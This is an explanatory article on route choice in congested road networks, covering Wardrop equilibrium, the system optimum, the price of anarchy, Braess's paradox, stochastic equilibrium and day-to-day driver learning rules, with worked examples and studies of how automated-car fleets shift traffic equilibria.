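# How Drivers' Learned Routes Approach Equilibrium in Congested Networks, and How Automated Cars Shift It

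## Route choice as a game, and what it means to replace drivers

Route choice is a driver's decision about which roads to take between two places. On congested roads, every extra car slows the cars around it, so a driver's best route depends on which routes the others take. Transport researchers therefore treat a morning's commute as a game in the game-theory sense, in which each player's outcome depends on everyone's choices. Commuters repeat the game every working day and change routes based on their earlier trips. The usual way to predict traffic is to find the equilibrium, the pattern of routes at which these changes stop. A newer question is how far the equilibrium moves once algorithms choose the routes of some of the cars.

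Suppose a commuter can drive into town by either of two roads. Route A is short and narrow, route B long and wide. Write x for the share of all traffic that takes A, and let the total be one unit, so that 1 − x takes B. The travel times in minutes are:

- Route A: 10 + 20x
- Route B: 20 + 10(1 − x)

An empty A takes 10 minutes and an empty B takes 20. Either road takes 30 minutes if everybody is on it.

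Now suppose 1,000 commuters split evenly between the two routes, so that A takes 20 minutes and B takes 25. A commuter who switches from B to A saves almost 5 minutes. The switch adds 0.02 minutes to the trip of each of the 500 drivers already on A, or 10 minutes in total. It also saves each of the 499 drivers still on B 0.01 minutes, or about 5 minutes in total. Together, the other 999 drivers lose about 5 minutes, and the commuter who switched bears none of that loss.

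Game theorists call this a congestion game, meaning that the cost of each resource, such as a road, depends only on how many players use it, not on which players they are. In a larger network, a route is a series of roads, and its cost is the sum of their costs.

### Equilibrium and optimum

While A is faster, drivers have a reason to switch from B, and each switch makes A slower and B faster. That reason disappears when the two travel times are equal, so 10 + 20x = 20 + 10(1 − x), which gives x = 2/3 and a trip of 23.33 minutes for everybody. This is the user equilibrium, or Wardrop equilibrium, in which every used route between two places takes the same time and no unused route is faster. Wardrop's *Some Theoretical Aspects of Road Traffic Research* (1952) described traffic as likely to settle into this pattern, since no driver in it could save time by switching roads. If B took 35 minutes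 even when empty, everyone would take A at 30 minutes, and that would also be an equilibrium, with no one using B. The definition doesn't guarantee that drivers will reach an equilibrium, which depends on how they learn from one day to the next.

The system optimum is the traffic pattern with the lowest total travel time over all vehicles. In the example, the total is x(10 + 20x) + (1 − x)(30 − 10x), which simplifies to 30x² − 30x + 30. It is lowest at x = 1/2. Drivers on A then need 20 minutes and drivers on B need 25, a mean of 22.5. The average trip is 0.83 minutes shorter than at the user equilibrium, but the half of the drivers who are on B have longer trips than at that equilibrium, and each of them can see that A is 5 minutes faster.

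The two patterns differ because drivers ignore the delay their trip adds to everyone else, called the external delay. The marginal cost of a trip is the vehicle's own travel time plus this external delay. One more car on A slows all the traffic there, so the external delay is 20x and the marginal cost is 10 + 40x. On B the external delay is 10(1 − x) and the marginal cost is 20 + 20(1 − x).

| | Share on A | Time on A | Time on B | Mean time | Marginal cost on A | Marginal cost on B |
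|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User equilibrium | 2/3 | 23.33 | 23.33 | 23.33 | 36.67 | 26.67 |
| System optimum | 1/2 | 20 | 25 | 22.5 | 30 | 30 |

At the user equilibrium, travel times are equal but marginal costs are not, and each car that moved from A to B would save drivers as a whole about 10 minutes. At the system optimum, the marginal costs are equal. Tolls can make this optimum an equilibrium for self-interested drivers. If drivers on A had to pay the equivalent of 10 minutes and drivers on B the equivalent of 5, travel time plus toll would come to 30 minutes on both roads at x = 1/2, and no driver would gain by switching.

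The price of anarchy is the total travel time at equilibrium (the worst one, if there are several) divided by the total at the system optimum. Here it is 23.33/22.5, or about 1.04. For a larger ratio, suppose one road always takes 60 minutes and another takes 60x, where x is the fraction of drivers using it. At equilibrium everybody takes the second road and needs 60 minutes, while an even split would give a mean of 45, so the ratio is 4/3. Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, proved that the ratio cannot exceed 4/3 in any network where each road's travel time is a linear function of its traffic.

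Correa and Stier-Moses (2010), in *Wardrop Equilibria*, give a short proof of the 4/3 bound. Let C be the total travel time at equilibrium and C* the total at the optimum. If every road's travel time stayed fixed at its equilibrium value, moving drivers to their system-optimal routes could not bring the total below C, because everyone already had a fastest route at those times. When travel times are allowed to change with traffic, the only savings come from roads that carry less traffic than at equilibrium. If a road's travel time rises linearly with traffic, the saving there is at most a quarter of the time drivers spent on it at equilibrium. So C ≤ C* + C/4, which gives C ≤ (4/3)C*. In the running example, only A carries less traffic at the optimum. The saving there is 0.5 × 3.33 = 1.67 minutes against a ceiling of 3.89, so the bound is far from tight in this case.

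The guarantee weakens with steeper curves. If the second road in the 60-minute example takes 60x⁴ minutes, the ratio is about 2.15, and it rises without limit as the exponent grows. The worst-case ratio depends on the shape of the travel-time curves, not on the layout of the network. Layout does affect whether a new road can lengthen everyone's trip, as happens in some networks. Transport researchers call this Braess's paradox.

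### A continuum of drivers, or a finite number

These calculations treat traffic as a fluid, so the share x can take any value and one driver's move changes no travel time. Real drivers come in whole numbers, and the natural condition for them is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own choice. Under Wardrop's condition, a driver on A compares A's time with B's current time, whereas under Nash's condition the driver compares it with the time B would take after they joined it.

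With n equal drivers in the running example, nobody on A gains by moving as long as x is at most 2/3 + 1/(3n), and nobody on B gains as long as x is at least 2/3 − 2/(3n). With ten drivers, six on A is a Nash equilibrium, with 22 minutes on A and 24 on B, because a seventh driver would raise A to 24. Seven on A is also a Nash equilibrium, with 24 minutes on A and 23 on B. Neither satisfies Wardrop's condition. With three drivers, the only Nash equilibrium puts two on A and one on B. Everyone then takes 23.33 minutes, so Wardrop's condition holds too. With 1,000 drivers there are two Nash equilibria, with 666 or 667 on A, and the roads' travel times differ by at most 0.02 minutes. The two conditions therefore coincide in the continuum and whenever n is divisible by three. For any other n, the number of drivers on A in a Nash equilibrium differs from the Wardrop value by less than one.

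In *Approximation and Convergence of Large Atomic Congestion Games*, Cominetti, Scarsini and colleagues (2020) proved that, under mild conditions, traffic in every Nash equilibrium converges to a Wardrop equilibrium as the number of players grows and each player's weight shrinks to zero. The result also covers drivers who choose at random. For example, if each of n drivers tosses a coin to choose between two identical roads, the number on one road has a standard deviation of 5 (5% of the traffic) when n is 100 and 50 (0.5%) when n is 10,000.

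*In Congestion Games, Taxes Achieve Optimal Approximation* (2021) notes that the distance between the two equilibria can be estimated only under further assumptions about road costs, and that they may converge only when the number of drivers is very large. Small games can also have Nash equilibria that are far apart. *Collaboration Between the City and Machine Learning Community is Crucial* (2025) describes a simulated network of 22 human drivers with two equilibria, one in which they all take the shorter route and one in which they all take the longer route. Total travel time differs between the two, but in both, no driver can gain by switching routes alone.

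### Origins of the model, and the road-delay formula

The economist Arthur Pigou introduced the two-road example in 1920. He imagined carts spreading over two roads until the trouble of driving was equal on both, and argued that a well-chosen tax on one road could improve the outcome. McDonald (2013), in *Pigou, Knight, Diminishing Returns, and Optimal Pigouvian Congestion Tolls*, recounts that Pigou meant the example to show that competitive industries with diminishing returns produce too much, and was not writing about traffic congestion. Frank Knight answered in 1924 that a private owner of the crowded road would charge the efficient price unprompted, and Pigou dropped the example from later editions. Transport economists took it up again in the 1950s.

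Wardrop offered equal journey times as a plausible guess. Nobody had yet studied a road network in enough detail to check it, and Wardrop acknowledged that comfort and the state of the roads also influence drivers. At about the same time, Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten analysed the equilibrium mathematically in *Studies in the Economics of Transportation* (1955, published as a book in 1956). Boyce, Mahmassani and Nagurney (2004), in *A Retrospective on Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten's Studies*, credit them with the first rigorous formulation of the equilibrium, as the solution of an optimisation problem, and with showing that total cost is lowest when marginal costs on the used routes are equal. No reviewer at the time saw the importance of that formulation. In 1973 the economist Robert Rosenthal proved that every congestion game with equally weighted players has an equilibrium in which nobody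 needs to randomise. His proof uses a potential function, a single quantity whose change tracks every player's gain from switching.

To apply any of this to a real road one needs a curve from traffic to travel time. The standard choice is the BPR formula, after the US Bureau of Public Roads, which published it in a 1964 manual:

t = t₀ (1 + 0.15 (q/Q)⁴)

Here t₀ is the travel time on the empty road, q the number of vehicles per hour and Q the road's capacity. At capacity the trip takes 15% longer than on an empty road, and at twice capacity it takes 3.4 times as long. Modellers adjust the two constants freely. Jamróz, Akman and colleagues (2024), in *Social impact of CAVs*, replace 0.15 with 1 and the exponent 4 with 2. Their shorter route then takes 5 minutes when empty, 10 at its capacity of 500 vehicles and 25 with 1,000. Route A's time in the running example, 10(1 + x/0.5), has the same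 form with an exponent of 1. The formula is static, with one travel time for a whole hour, and it leaves out traffic lights, accidents and the growth of queues, so it is at best a rough approximation of a real street.

### The replacement experiment

To find out how automated cars affect such a system, researchers run a replacement experiment. Human drivers choose routes day after day until the traffic settles. The researchers then replace a share α of the drivers with automated cars, whose routes an algorithm chooses, and keep the roads and the total number of vehicles the same. When the traffic settles again, they compare it with the settled traffic before the replacement.

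*Social implications of coexistence of CAVs and human drivers* (Jamróz, Akman and colleagues, 2025) simulates 1,000 drivers choosing between two routes. The drivers have 100 days to settle, and their travel times are recorded over the next 100 days. On day 200, automated cars replace some of the drivers. After another 100 days of adjustment, travel times are recorded again from day 301 to day 400. The difference between the humans' mean time before the replacement and the automated cars' mean time afterward is what a driver gains or loses by converting. The change in the humans' own times shows how the replacement affects those who keep driving.

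They also track the optimality gap and the equity gap. The optimality gap is the mean travel time minus its value at the system optimum, and the equity gap is the standard deviation of travel times across drivers. In the running example, the user equilibrium has an optimality gap of 0.83 minutes and an equity gap of zero. At the system optimum, the optimality gap is zero and the equity gap is 2.5 minutes.

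The comparison's reliability depends on the "before" state. If the human drivers' route choices were still drifting on day 200, some of the later change would have happened anyway. If the network has several equilibria, replacing drivers may move traffic from one to another, and the change then depends partly on where the system started. The fixed share α is also an assumption. In *Market share maximizing strategies of CAV fleet operators may cause chaos* (2025), every driver chooses each day between driving and riding with the fleet, so α becomes an outcome of the experiment.

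Noise is a further problem on real roads. Wardrop worked out sample sizes for before-and-after studies of journey times, whose standard deviation is often about a quarter of the mean. Detecting a 10% change takes about 160 timed runs before and 160 after, if the risks of a false alarm and of missing a real change are each set at 5%. In the running example, the whole gap between user equilibrium and system optimum is 3.6%. Detecting it would take nearly 1,300 runs before and as many after, by the same formula.

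If an automated car, like the driver it replaces, seeks the fastest trip, has the same information, chooses its route independently and takes up the same space on the road, then the equation for the user equilibrium is unchanged, and x stays at 2/3 whatever α is. A predicted shift in the equilibrium therefore has to come from a difference in goal, information, coordination or effect on road capacity.

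An automated car can be set to minimise its own travel time plus w times the delay it causes others. At w = 0 it behaves like a self-interested driver with good information, and at w = 1 it minimises the full marginal cost. At the user equilibrium, both roads take the same time, but route B has a marginal cost 10 minutes lower, so a car with w = 1 prefers it. An operator can also set a shared goal for many cars. Jamróz and colleagues consider operators who minimise the travel time of the fleet, of human drivers or of everybody, and operators who try to slow human drivers down, with or without regard to the fleet's own travel time.

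Differences in information can be just as large. The simulated humans learn only the travel time of the road they took that day, and each has fixed personal preferences that make the routes harder to compare. The operator knows the exact times on both roads and, before sending out any cars, predicts perfectly how many humans will take each one.

A fleet is a group of automated cars that one operator routes towards one goal, so it acts as a single large player. If it has 300 of the 1,000 cars, sending them all to A adds 6 minutes to every trip there, including its own. Nash equilibria converge to Wardrop equilibria only if each player's share of the traffic shrinks towards zero, so Wardrop's condition does not describe the operator's choice.

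The effect on capacity is different because it changes the travel-time curves themselves. Automated cars that follow one another closely in platoons might each need less road. Correa and Stier-Moses describe the usual way to model mixed vehicle types, which is to make congestion depend on a weighted count of vehicles. An automated car might then count as, say, 0.8 of an ordinary one in the formula for A. Jamróz and colleagues exclude this effect by assuming that automated cars drive exactly as human-driven ones do and differ only in route choice.

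## Calculating the equilibrium of an all-human network

Setting two travel times equal was enough to solve the running example. A city has millions of possible routes, many of which share roads, so a modeller needs a more systematic procedure. When all drivers are human, it has four steps:

1. List the routes that drivers might plausibly take between each origin and destination.
2. Write each road's travel time as a function of its traffic, and each route's time as the sum over its roads.
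3. Find the traffic pattern that minimises the potential function, with every driver assigned to some route.
4. Check that all used routes between the same two places take equal time and that no unused route is faster.

For small networks, Boyles, Lownes and Unnikrishnan (2025), in *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I*, replace step 3 by solving directly for the number of drivers on each route that makes travel times equal. In their example, 7,000 drivers choose between two roads. The first has a free-flow time of 20 minutes and a capacity of 4,400 vehicles an hour, and the second has a free-flow time of 10 minutes and a capacity of 2,200. Under the BPR formula, both roads take 21.0 minutes when 3,376 drivers use the first and 3,624 use the second.

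Step 4 catches mistakes in the list of routes. In the earlier case where B takes 35 minutes even when empty, setting the times equal gives x = 1.17, which is more than all the traffic. The modeller then drops B and puts everybody on A, and the check succeeds. If the list leaves out a good route, the used routes have equal times but the missing one is faster, so the modeller adds it and solves again.

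### The potential function

When a smooth function of the route flows is at its minimum for a fixed number of drivers, its derivative with respect to flow is the same for every used route and no lower for any unused one. Otherwise, moving a little traffic between routes would reduce the function. Wardrop's condition has the same form, with travel times in place of derivatives. So if the function's derivative with respect to each route's flow is that route's travel time, its minimum is a user equilibrium.

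Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten found such a function. For each road r, take the area under its travel-time curve t from zero up to its current traffic f, and add up the areas:

Φ = Σ ∫₀^f t(u) du, summed over all roads

A little more traffic on a route raises the area for each of its roads in proportion to that road's current time, so Φ rises in proportion to the time of the whole route. If a small amount of traffic d moves from a route that takes T₁ minutes to one that takes T₂, Φ changes by d(T₂ − T₁). That is negative whenever the new route is faster. In the running example,

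Φ = 10x + 10x² + 20(1 − x) + 5(1 − x)² = 15x² − 20x + 25

The derivative is 30x − 20, which is A's time minus B's. It is −5 at an even split, where A is 5 minutes faster, and zero at x = 2/3.

The potential differs from the total travel time. At the equilibrium it is 18.33, while the mean trip takes 23.33 minutes. Morandi (2021), in *Bridging the user equilibrium and the system optimum in static traffic assignment*, calls the potential a mathematical construction with no economic meaning. Boyles and colleagues find that answer unsatisfying and compare Φ to potential energy, with travel time as a force that pushes drivers off slow routes. Sandholm (2000), in *Potential Games with Continuous Player Sets*, proved that the potential is proportional to total travel time if 1% more traffic lengthens the trip by the same percentage on every road. Without their fixed minutes, the two roads of the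 running example would take 20x and 10(1 − x), and the equilibrium and the optimum would both be at x = 1/3.

*A class of games possessing pure-strategy Nash equilibria* (Rosenthal, 1973) uses a sum instead of an integral for a finite number of drivers. A road with k cars contributes the travel time with one car, plus the time with two cars, and so on up to k. The potential is the total over all roads. A driver who switches roads removes the last term from the old road's sum, which is their current travel time, and adds their new travel time to the other road's sum. The potential therefore changes by exactly the driver's own gain or loss in time. Every improving switch lowers it, and because there are finitely many traffic patterns, improving switches made one at a time must end in a Nash equilibrium. Proofs that daily learning converges use the same argument.

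With ten drivers in the running example, A takes 10 + 2k minutes with k cars on it, and B takes 20 minutes plus one minute per car. The potential is 195 with five drivers on A, 192 with six, 192 with seven and 195 with eight. A driver who moves from B to A when A has five cars cuts their travel time from 25 minutes to 22, and the potential also falls by 3. The potential is lowest with six or seven drivers on A, which are the two Nash equilibria found earlier. With 1,000 drivers, the lowest potential per driver is 18.34, almost the value for the continuum.

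### What the equilibrium leaves open

If each road's travel time depends only on its own traffic, and rises continuously and strictly with it, there is exactly one equilibrium pattern of road flows. This is because each term of Φ then curves upward, so Φ has a single lowest point. In the running example, the second derivative of Φ is 30 everywhere.

The flows on whole routes usually aren't unique at equilibrium. Suppose 60 cars drive from home to a bridge and on to work, with two roads for each half of the trip. At equilibrium, each of the first two roads carries 30 cars, and the second two carry 40 and 20. These roads form four routes, and Boyles and colleagues give two ways to split the cars among them, either 20, 10, 20 and 10 or 30, 0, 10 and 20. Both put the same traffic on every road, so travel times are the same in both and no driver has a reason to switch. Any weighted average of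 the two is also an equilibrium.

Even a unique set of route flows doesn't identify which drivers take each route. When x = 2/3 and all drivers are alike, any two-thirds of them could be on A. This doesn't affect total delay, but it matters when a planner asks which neighbourhoods' residents use a road, or how many of its cars still have cold engines and pollute more. Modellers often pick the route flows with the highest entropy, which are roughly those that could arise in the most ways if drivers chose independently among equally fast routes. In the example, these flows are 20, 10, 20 and 10. Boyles and colleagues know of little or no research that tests this choice directly.

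### Braess's paradox

The equilibrium in the running example wastes less than a minute per trip, but in 1968 the mathematician Dietrich Braess described a network in which the equilibrium wastes far more. In the usual version, 4,000 drivers travel from a start to an end through either a north or a south junction. On the northern route, the first road takes T/100 minutes with T cars on it, and the second always takes 45 minutes. The southern route has the same two types of road in the opposite order. The drivers split evenly, so each trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

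Now the city opens a link with zero travel time from the north junction to the south junction. The first driver to use both congestible roads and the link needs about 40 minutes, so others follow. Once all 4,000 do so, each of those roads takes 40 minutes and the trip takes 80. A driver who returned to an old route would need 40 + 45 = 85 minutes, so nobody switches back.

The potential falls from 220,000 to 160,000 during this change, while total travel time rises from 260,000 to 320,000 minutes. Each switch saves time for the driver who makes it, but together the switches slow other drivers by more. At the system optimum, 500 drivers would use the link and the mean trip would take 64.7 minutes, so the price of anarchy is about 1.24. The optimum is hard to sustain without tolls because those 500 drivers would take 45 minutes and everyone else 67.5.

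A new link can lengthen trips even when it takes time to cross. Boyles and colleagues work through a version with six vehicles, in which the new road takes 10 minutes plus one minute for each car on it, and every trip lengthens from 83 minutes to 92. Adding another parallel road to the running example could never lengthen trips. In Braess's network, by contrast, the link lets drivers use both of the roads that are most sensitive to traffic in one trip.

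### Drivers who misjudge travel times

The user equilibrium assumes that drivers can tell a 23-minute route from a 24-minute one. *Wardrop Equilibrium Can Be Boundedly Rational* (Li, Wang and Nie, 2023) traces the main alternative, the stochastic user equilibrium, to Daganzo and Sheffi (1977). In this equilibrium, each driver takes the route they believe is fastest, but their beliefs contain random errors.

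Suppose a driver believes that A takes t_A − e_A minutes and B takes t_B − e_B. The errors are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve for which the probability of a value below e is exp(−exp(−e/s)). The driver chooses A if e_B is less than e_A + t_B − t_A. For a given e_A, the probability of that is exp(−exp(−(e_A + t_B − t_A)/s)). To average this over all values of e_A, substitute v = exp(−e_A/s). The average becomes the integral of exp(−v(1 + k)) for v from zero to infinity, with k = exp((t_A − t_B)/s), and its value is 1/(1 + k). This is the logit formula:

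share on A = 1 / (1 + exp((t_A − t_B)/s))

With more than two routes, each route's share is proportional to exp(−t/s). At s = 5 minutes, the error on each route has a standard deviation of about 6.4 minutes.

The shares depend on the travel times and the times depend on the shares, so the modeller looks for a value of x whose travel times lead to the same x. In the running example, this means solving x = 1/(1 + exp((30x − 20)/s)) numerically.

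| s (minutes) | Share on A | Time on A | Time on B | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (user equilibrium) | 0.667 | 23.3 | 23.3 | 23.3 |
| 1 | 0.647 | 22.9 | 23.5 | 23.1 |
| 5 | 0.599 | 22.0 | 24.0 | 22.8 |
| 20 | 0.545 | 20.9 | 24.5 | 22.6 |
| Without limit | 0.500 | 20.0 | 25.0 | 22.5 |

The same solution minimises Φ + s[x ln x + (1 − x) ln(1 − x)]. The added term is lowest at an even split, and a larger s gives it more weight. Both parts curve upward, so this equilibrium is unique too.

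In this network, drivers lose less time on average when they make mistakes than when they make none. Errors move some traffic from the more popular road, A, to B, where each car delays other drivers less. Very large errors do no harm either, because they split traffic almost evenly, and an even split is the system optimum.

In other networks, errors can lengthen the average trip. Boyles and colleagues use a network in which 30 vehicles choose between a road that always takes 50 minutes and one that takes 45 minutes plus one minute for each vehicle on it. At the user equilibrium, 5 vehicles take the second road and every trip takes 50 minutes. At the optimum, only 2.5 would take it. With s = 5, about 9 vehicles take it, their trips last 54 minutes, and the mean over all vehicles rises to 51.3. When there are two routes, small errors shorten the average trip if the more popular route has the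 larger external delay, and lengthen it if that route has the smaller one.

The random term can also represent things other than time that drivers care about, such as comfort or scenery. The traffic prediction is the same, but a driver on B would then be following a preference rather than making a mistake, so moving them to A would not necessarily make them better off.

The logit formula treats the errors on different routes as independent, which is inaccurate when routes overlap. If B split into two variants that differ by a single side street, the formula would count them as two routes and, at equal travel times, raise B's combined share from one half to two thirds. The probit model, which uses normally distributed errors that can be correlated, avoids most of this problem but usually requires simulation. Another difficulty is that s may differ between places and groups of drivers. Li and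 colleagues think one reason practitioners still use Wardrop's equilibrium is that these models depend on hidden behavioural parameters.

### Judging whether the calculation has converged

In a large network, a computer approaches the equilibrium by repeatedly finding the fastest routes at current travel times, moving some traffic onto them and recalculating the times. If it moved all the traffic each time, everyone in the running example would switch back and forth between A and B forever. The method of successive averages avoids this by moving half of the traffic in the first round, a third in the second, a quarter in the third and so on. Starting with everyone on A, it gives x = 1/2 and then x = 2/3, which happens to be exactly the equilibrium.

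To decide when to stop, modellers usually calculate the relative gap:

relative gap = (total travel time) / (total if every driver had the fastest route's current time) − 1

The gap is zero at a user equilibrium and positive everywhere else. In the three patterns just described, it is 50%, 12.5% and zero. Boyles and colleagues consider a gap between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁶ small enough for most purposes. They warn against stopping only because the flows have stopped changing, since a faulty program can get stuck far from equilibrium. Software packages also define the gap in different ways, so comparing gaps from two packages requires knowing both formulas.

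A loose tolerance can hide the effect under study. At a relative gap of 1%, x could be 0.645 in the running example, which would make the mean time 0.20 minutes too low. That error is a quarter of the difference between user equilibrium and system optimum. If a replacement experiment compared two such runs, the shift it found could come from the solver. The relative gap also doesn't suit the stochastic user equilibrium, where some drivers take slower routes, knowingly or not. At s = 5, even the exact solution has a relative gap of 3.7%, so the right test is whether the route shares match the logit formula.

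### Where the method breaks down

The potential exists only if delays are symmetric, meaning that an extra driver on one route slows another route as much as an extra driver there would slow the first. Delays are symmetric when each road's travel time depends only on its own traffic, because two routes then affect each other only through the roads they share. Symmetry fails at many junctions. Where a side road meets a main road, cars on the side road wait for gaps, while cars on the main road barely slow down. Sandholm shows that a potential always exists when identical drivers have just two routes, so it can fail to exist only when there are at least three routes or more than one kind of driver.

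Without a potential, there is nothing to minimise in step 3, although an equilibrium still exists if travel times change continuously with traffic. One remedy is diagonalisation. The program calculates each road's curve as if traffic on all other roads were fixed, takes a step towards equilibrium using those curves, and then updates them. Boyles and colleagues report that this converges to a unique equilibrium if, roughly, each road's travel time depends more on its own traffic than on traffic elsewhere. If that condition fails, the method may not converge, though it typically does if it starts close to an equilibrium.

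A network may also have several equilibria. In an extreme case, 600 cars choose between two roads, and traffic on each road slows the other. Each road's travel time in minutes is its own traffic, in hundreds of cars, plus twice the other road's. If everybody takes the same road, the trip takes 6 minutes and the empty road would take 12, so nobody switches. This is an equilibrium whichever road they share. An even split, at 9 minutes each, is also an equilibrium, but it is fragile because a slight imbalance makes the busier road faster. Delays here are symmetric and a potential exists, but the even split is at the potential's maximum. A solver returns only one of the three patterns, so a careful modeller runs it from several starting points.

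Differences between drivers can have the same effect even on ordinary roads. Milchtaich (2005) notes in *Topological Conditions for Uniqueness of Equilibrium in Networks* that equilibrium traffic need not be unique if congestion affects users unequally or their preferences differ. This becomes relevant once automated cars and human drivers share a network. Drivers who tolerate slightly slower routes produce a range of equilibria. If nobody in the running example switches routes to save less than a minute, any x between 0.633 and 0.700 can persist.

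The travel-time curves may themselves change in response to traffic. Boyles and colleagues describe two roads that meet at a traffic light, where an engineer repeatedly adjusts the green times to suit the latest flows and drivers change routes after each adjustment. The equilibrium travel time rises from 2.11 minutes to 5.11 after ten adjustments and 16.58 after twenty. Each equilibrium is correct for its signal timing, but a forecast based on the first would miss nearly all of the later delay.

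## Choosing a model of how drivers learn, and when it reaches equilibrium

Whether drivers reach an equilibrium depends on how they use earlier trips to choose the next one. Modellers describe this with day-to-day dynamics, which are rules that predict tomorrow's route choices from today's choices and travel times. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (Sun and Li, 2025) sorts these rules into two families. Switching rules move drivers directly from slower routes to faster ones. Under valuation rules, drivers keep a running estimate of each route's value and use those estimates to choose.

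### Six rules for the running example

D is route A's travel time minus route B's, so it is negative while A is faster. In the running example, D = 30x − 20. Tomorrow's share on A is x′. In the valuation rules, v is how much slower drivers consider A to be than B, and v′ is its value tomorrow.

| Rule | Update | What a driver must know | Where it comes to rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better replies | One driver switches if the other route would still be faster with them on it | The other route's time after the switch | Nash equilibrium |
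| Pairwise switching | x′ = x − η(1 − x)D if A is faster; x′ = x − ηxD if B is faster | Today's time on both routes | User equilibrium |
| Imitation | x′ = x − ηx(1 − x)D | Another driver's route and time | User equilibrium, or everybody on one route |
| Multiplicative weights | x′/(1 − x′) = exp(−ηD) · x/(1 − x) | Today's time on both routes | User equilibrium, or everybody on one route |
| Weighted average | v′ = (1 − m)v + mD, then x′ = 1/(1 + exp(v′/s)) | Today's time on both routes | Stochastic user equilibrium |
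| Cumulative logit | v′ = v + cD, then x′ = 1/(1 + exp(v′/s)) | Today's time on both routes | User equilibrium |

The better-reply model suits a finite number of drivers. Rosenthal proved that the switching ends if drivers move one at a time, but it may never end if they move simultaneously. Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras (2017), in *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games*, give the example of two drivers who start on the same one of two identical roads. Both move to the empty road, then both move back, and this repeats forever.

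Smith proposed pairwise switching in 1984. Between any two routes, drivers switch from the slower to the faster at a rate proportional to both the time difference and the traffic on the slower route. In a daily version, each driver on the slower route switches each day with a probability of η times the time difference. If η is 0.02 per minute and route A is 5 minutes faster than route B, a tenth of the drivers on B switch to A that day.

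Under imitation, a driver compares travel times with another driver chosen at random and copies that driver's route with a probability of η times the minutes it would save. Popular routes therefore attract drivers faster than little-used ones. Suppose that only 1% of traffic is on A, which is then 19.7 minutes faster. At η = 0.02, pairwise switching would move another 39% of all traffic to A the next day, while imitation would move only 0.4%. If nobody uses A, there is nobody to copy, so A stays empty however fast it is. Game theorists call the continuous-time version of this rule the replicator dynamics.

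Multiplicative weights comes from machine learning, where it is also called Hedge. A driver holds a probability for each route, multiplies it by exp(−η × the route's time today), and rescales the results to add up to one. When η is small, x changes almost exactly as it does under imitation. Krichene, Drighès and Bayen (2014), in *Learning Nash Equilibria in Congestion Games*, use this link to derive results for one rule from the other.

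The weighted average dates to Horowitz, also in 1984. Drivers give weight m, between 0 and 1, to today's travel times and 1 − m to their previous valuation. They then choose routes by the logit formula, with perception errors of spread s. *Statistical Inference of Day-to-Day Traffic Dynamics* (2026) still builds on this rule to estimate how quickly commuters learn. Cumulative logit uses the same choice formula, but it multiplies each day's travel times by a positive weight c and adds them up instead of averaging them.

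### Three days of learning

Suppose drivers follow multiplicative weights with η = 0.1 and start from an even split. On day 1, A takes 20 minutes and B takes 25, so D = −5. The odds of choosing A rise from 1 to exp(0.5) = 1.649, which puts 1.649/2.649 = 62.2% of traffic on A on day 2. A is then only 1.33 minutes faster, so the odds grow by a factor of 1.14. After the third update, A's share is within half a percentage point of equilibrium.

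| Day | Share on A | Time on A | Time on B | Mean time | Potential Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 20.00 | 25.00 | 22.50 | 18.750 |
| 2 | 0.622 | 22.45 | 23.78 | 22.95 | 18.363 |
| 3 | 0.653 | 23.06 | 23.47 | 23.20 | 18.336 |
| 4 | 0.662 | 23.25 | 23.38 | 23.29 | 18.334 |

The even split on day 1 is the system optimum, and these drivers move away from it as they learn. The average trip gets longer each day, while the potential falls towards its minimum of 18.333.

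### Why switching to faster routes leads to equilibrium

The potential falls in this way under a large class of rules, and that is the core of the standard convergence proof. Sandholm gave it for potential games with a continuum of players. For traffic, the argument runs as follows:

1. Since the slope of Φ with respect to a route's traffic is that route's travel time, Φ changes at a rate equal to the sum, over all routes, of travel time multiplied by the rate at which the route gains or loses traffic.
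2. If drivers move only to faster routes, the sum is negative, and Φ falls for as long as traffic keeps shifting.
3. Φ has a minimum, so it cannot fall forever. Traffic cannot cycle either, because a cycle would bring back an earlier pattern together with its earlier, higher Φ. The traffic must approach patterns at which the rule produces no further change.
4. If the rule stops only when no driver has a faster route, those patterns are user equilibria.

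In the running example, Φ changes at D times the rate of change of x, as step 1 shows. When A is faster, pairwise switching makes this rate −η(1 − x)D², which is negative until the two travel times are equal.

Step 2 is stricter than Sandholm's proof requires. Some drivers may move to slower routes, as long as the sum in step 1 stays negative whenever traffic is shifting. He calls this condition positive correlation, and the condition in step 4 noncomplacency. Imitation satisfies positive correlation but not noncomplacency, because it can stop with everybody on a slow route. He considers that outcome unreasonable in most economic settings. The proof still covers imitation as long as no route's share of traffic shrinks to zero along the way.

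When there are several equilibria, the proof shows that only those at a local minimum of Φ survive a disturbance. The even split between two roads that slow each other is not at a local minimum, so it does not survive. The proof doesn't determine which equilibrium drivers will reach.

The argument also requires a potential, which may not exist if delays are asymmetric. It further requires a rule that responds smoothly to travel times, so it doesn't cover a rule that sends every driver to yesterday's fastest route, because that response jumps when D changes sign.

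The strongest assumption is that adjustment is continuous. Commuters change routes once a day, and a daily change can be large. If a share d of all traffic moves from B to A, Φ changes by Dd + 15d². The term Dd is the gain the drivers expected from the old travel times, and 15d² arises because their switch slows A and speeds up B. From an even split, Φ falls only if d is less than 1/3, twice the distance to the equilibrium. If 40% of all traffic switched at once, Φ would rise from 18.75 to 19.15, even though each of those drivers chose the route that was faster the day before. Li and colleagues point out more generally that continuous-time models achieve stability by letting the rate of adjustment be arbitrarily small. Real drivers may adjust faster, and if they adjust too strongly, traffic can overshoot the equilibrium or even become chaotic.

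One rule, a variant of multiplicative weights, has been proven to converge even when drivers update in daily steps. Drivers multiply each route's probability by 1 − η × time instead of by the exponential. Palaiopanos and colleagues proved that in every congestion game with finitely many drivers, this lowers the expected potential each day until the probabilities stop changing. If every route starts with a positive probability, the end point is a Nash equilibrium. Drivers may have different values of η, as long as 1 − η × time is always positive. In the running example no trip exceeds 30 minutes, so η must be below 1/30. Under the exponential version with a large enough η, the probabilities can alternate forever, even with two drivers on two identical roads.

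### Drivers who see only their own trip

Most of these rules require drivers to know how long the other route would have taken. Krichene and colleagues think this is reasonable for roads, since many agencies and online services measure and publish delays. But a driver without such a service learns only how long their own trip took.

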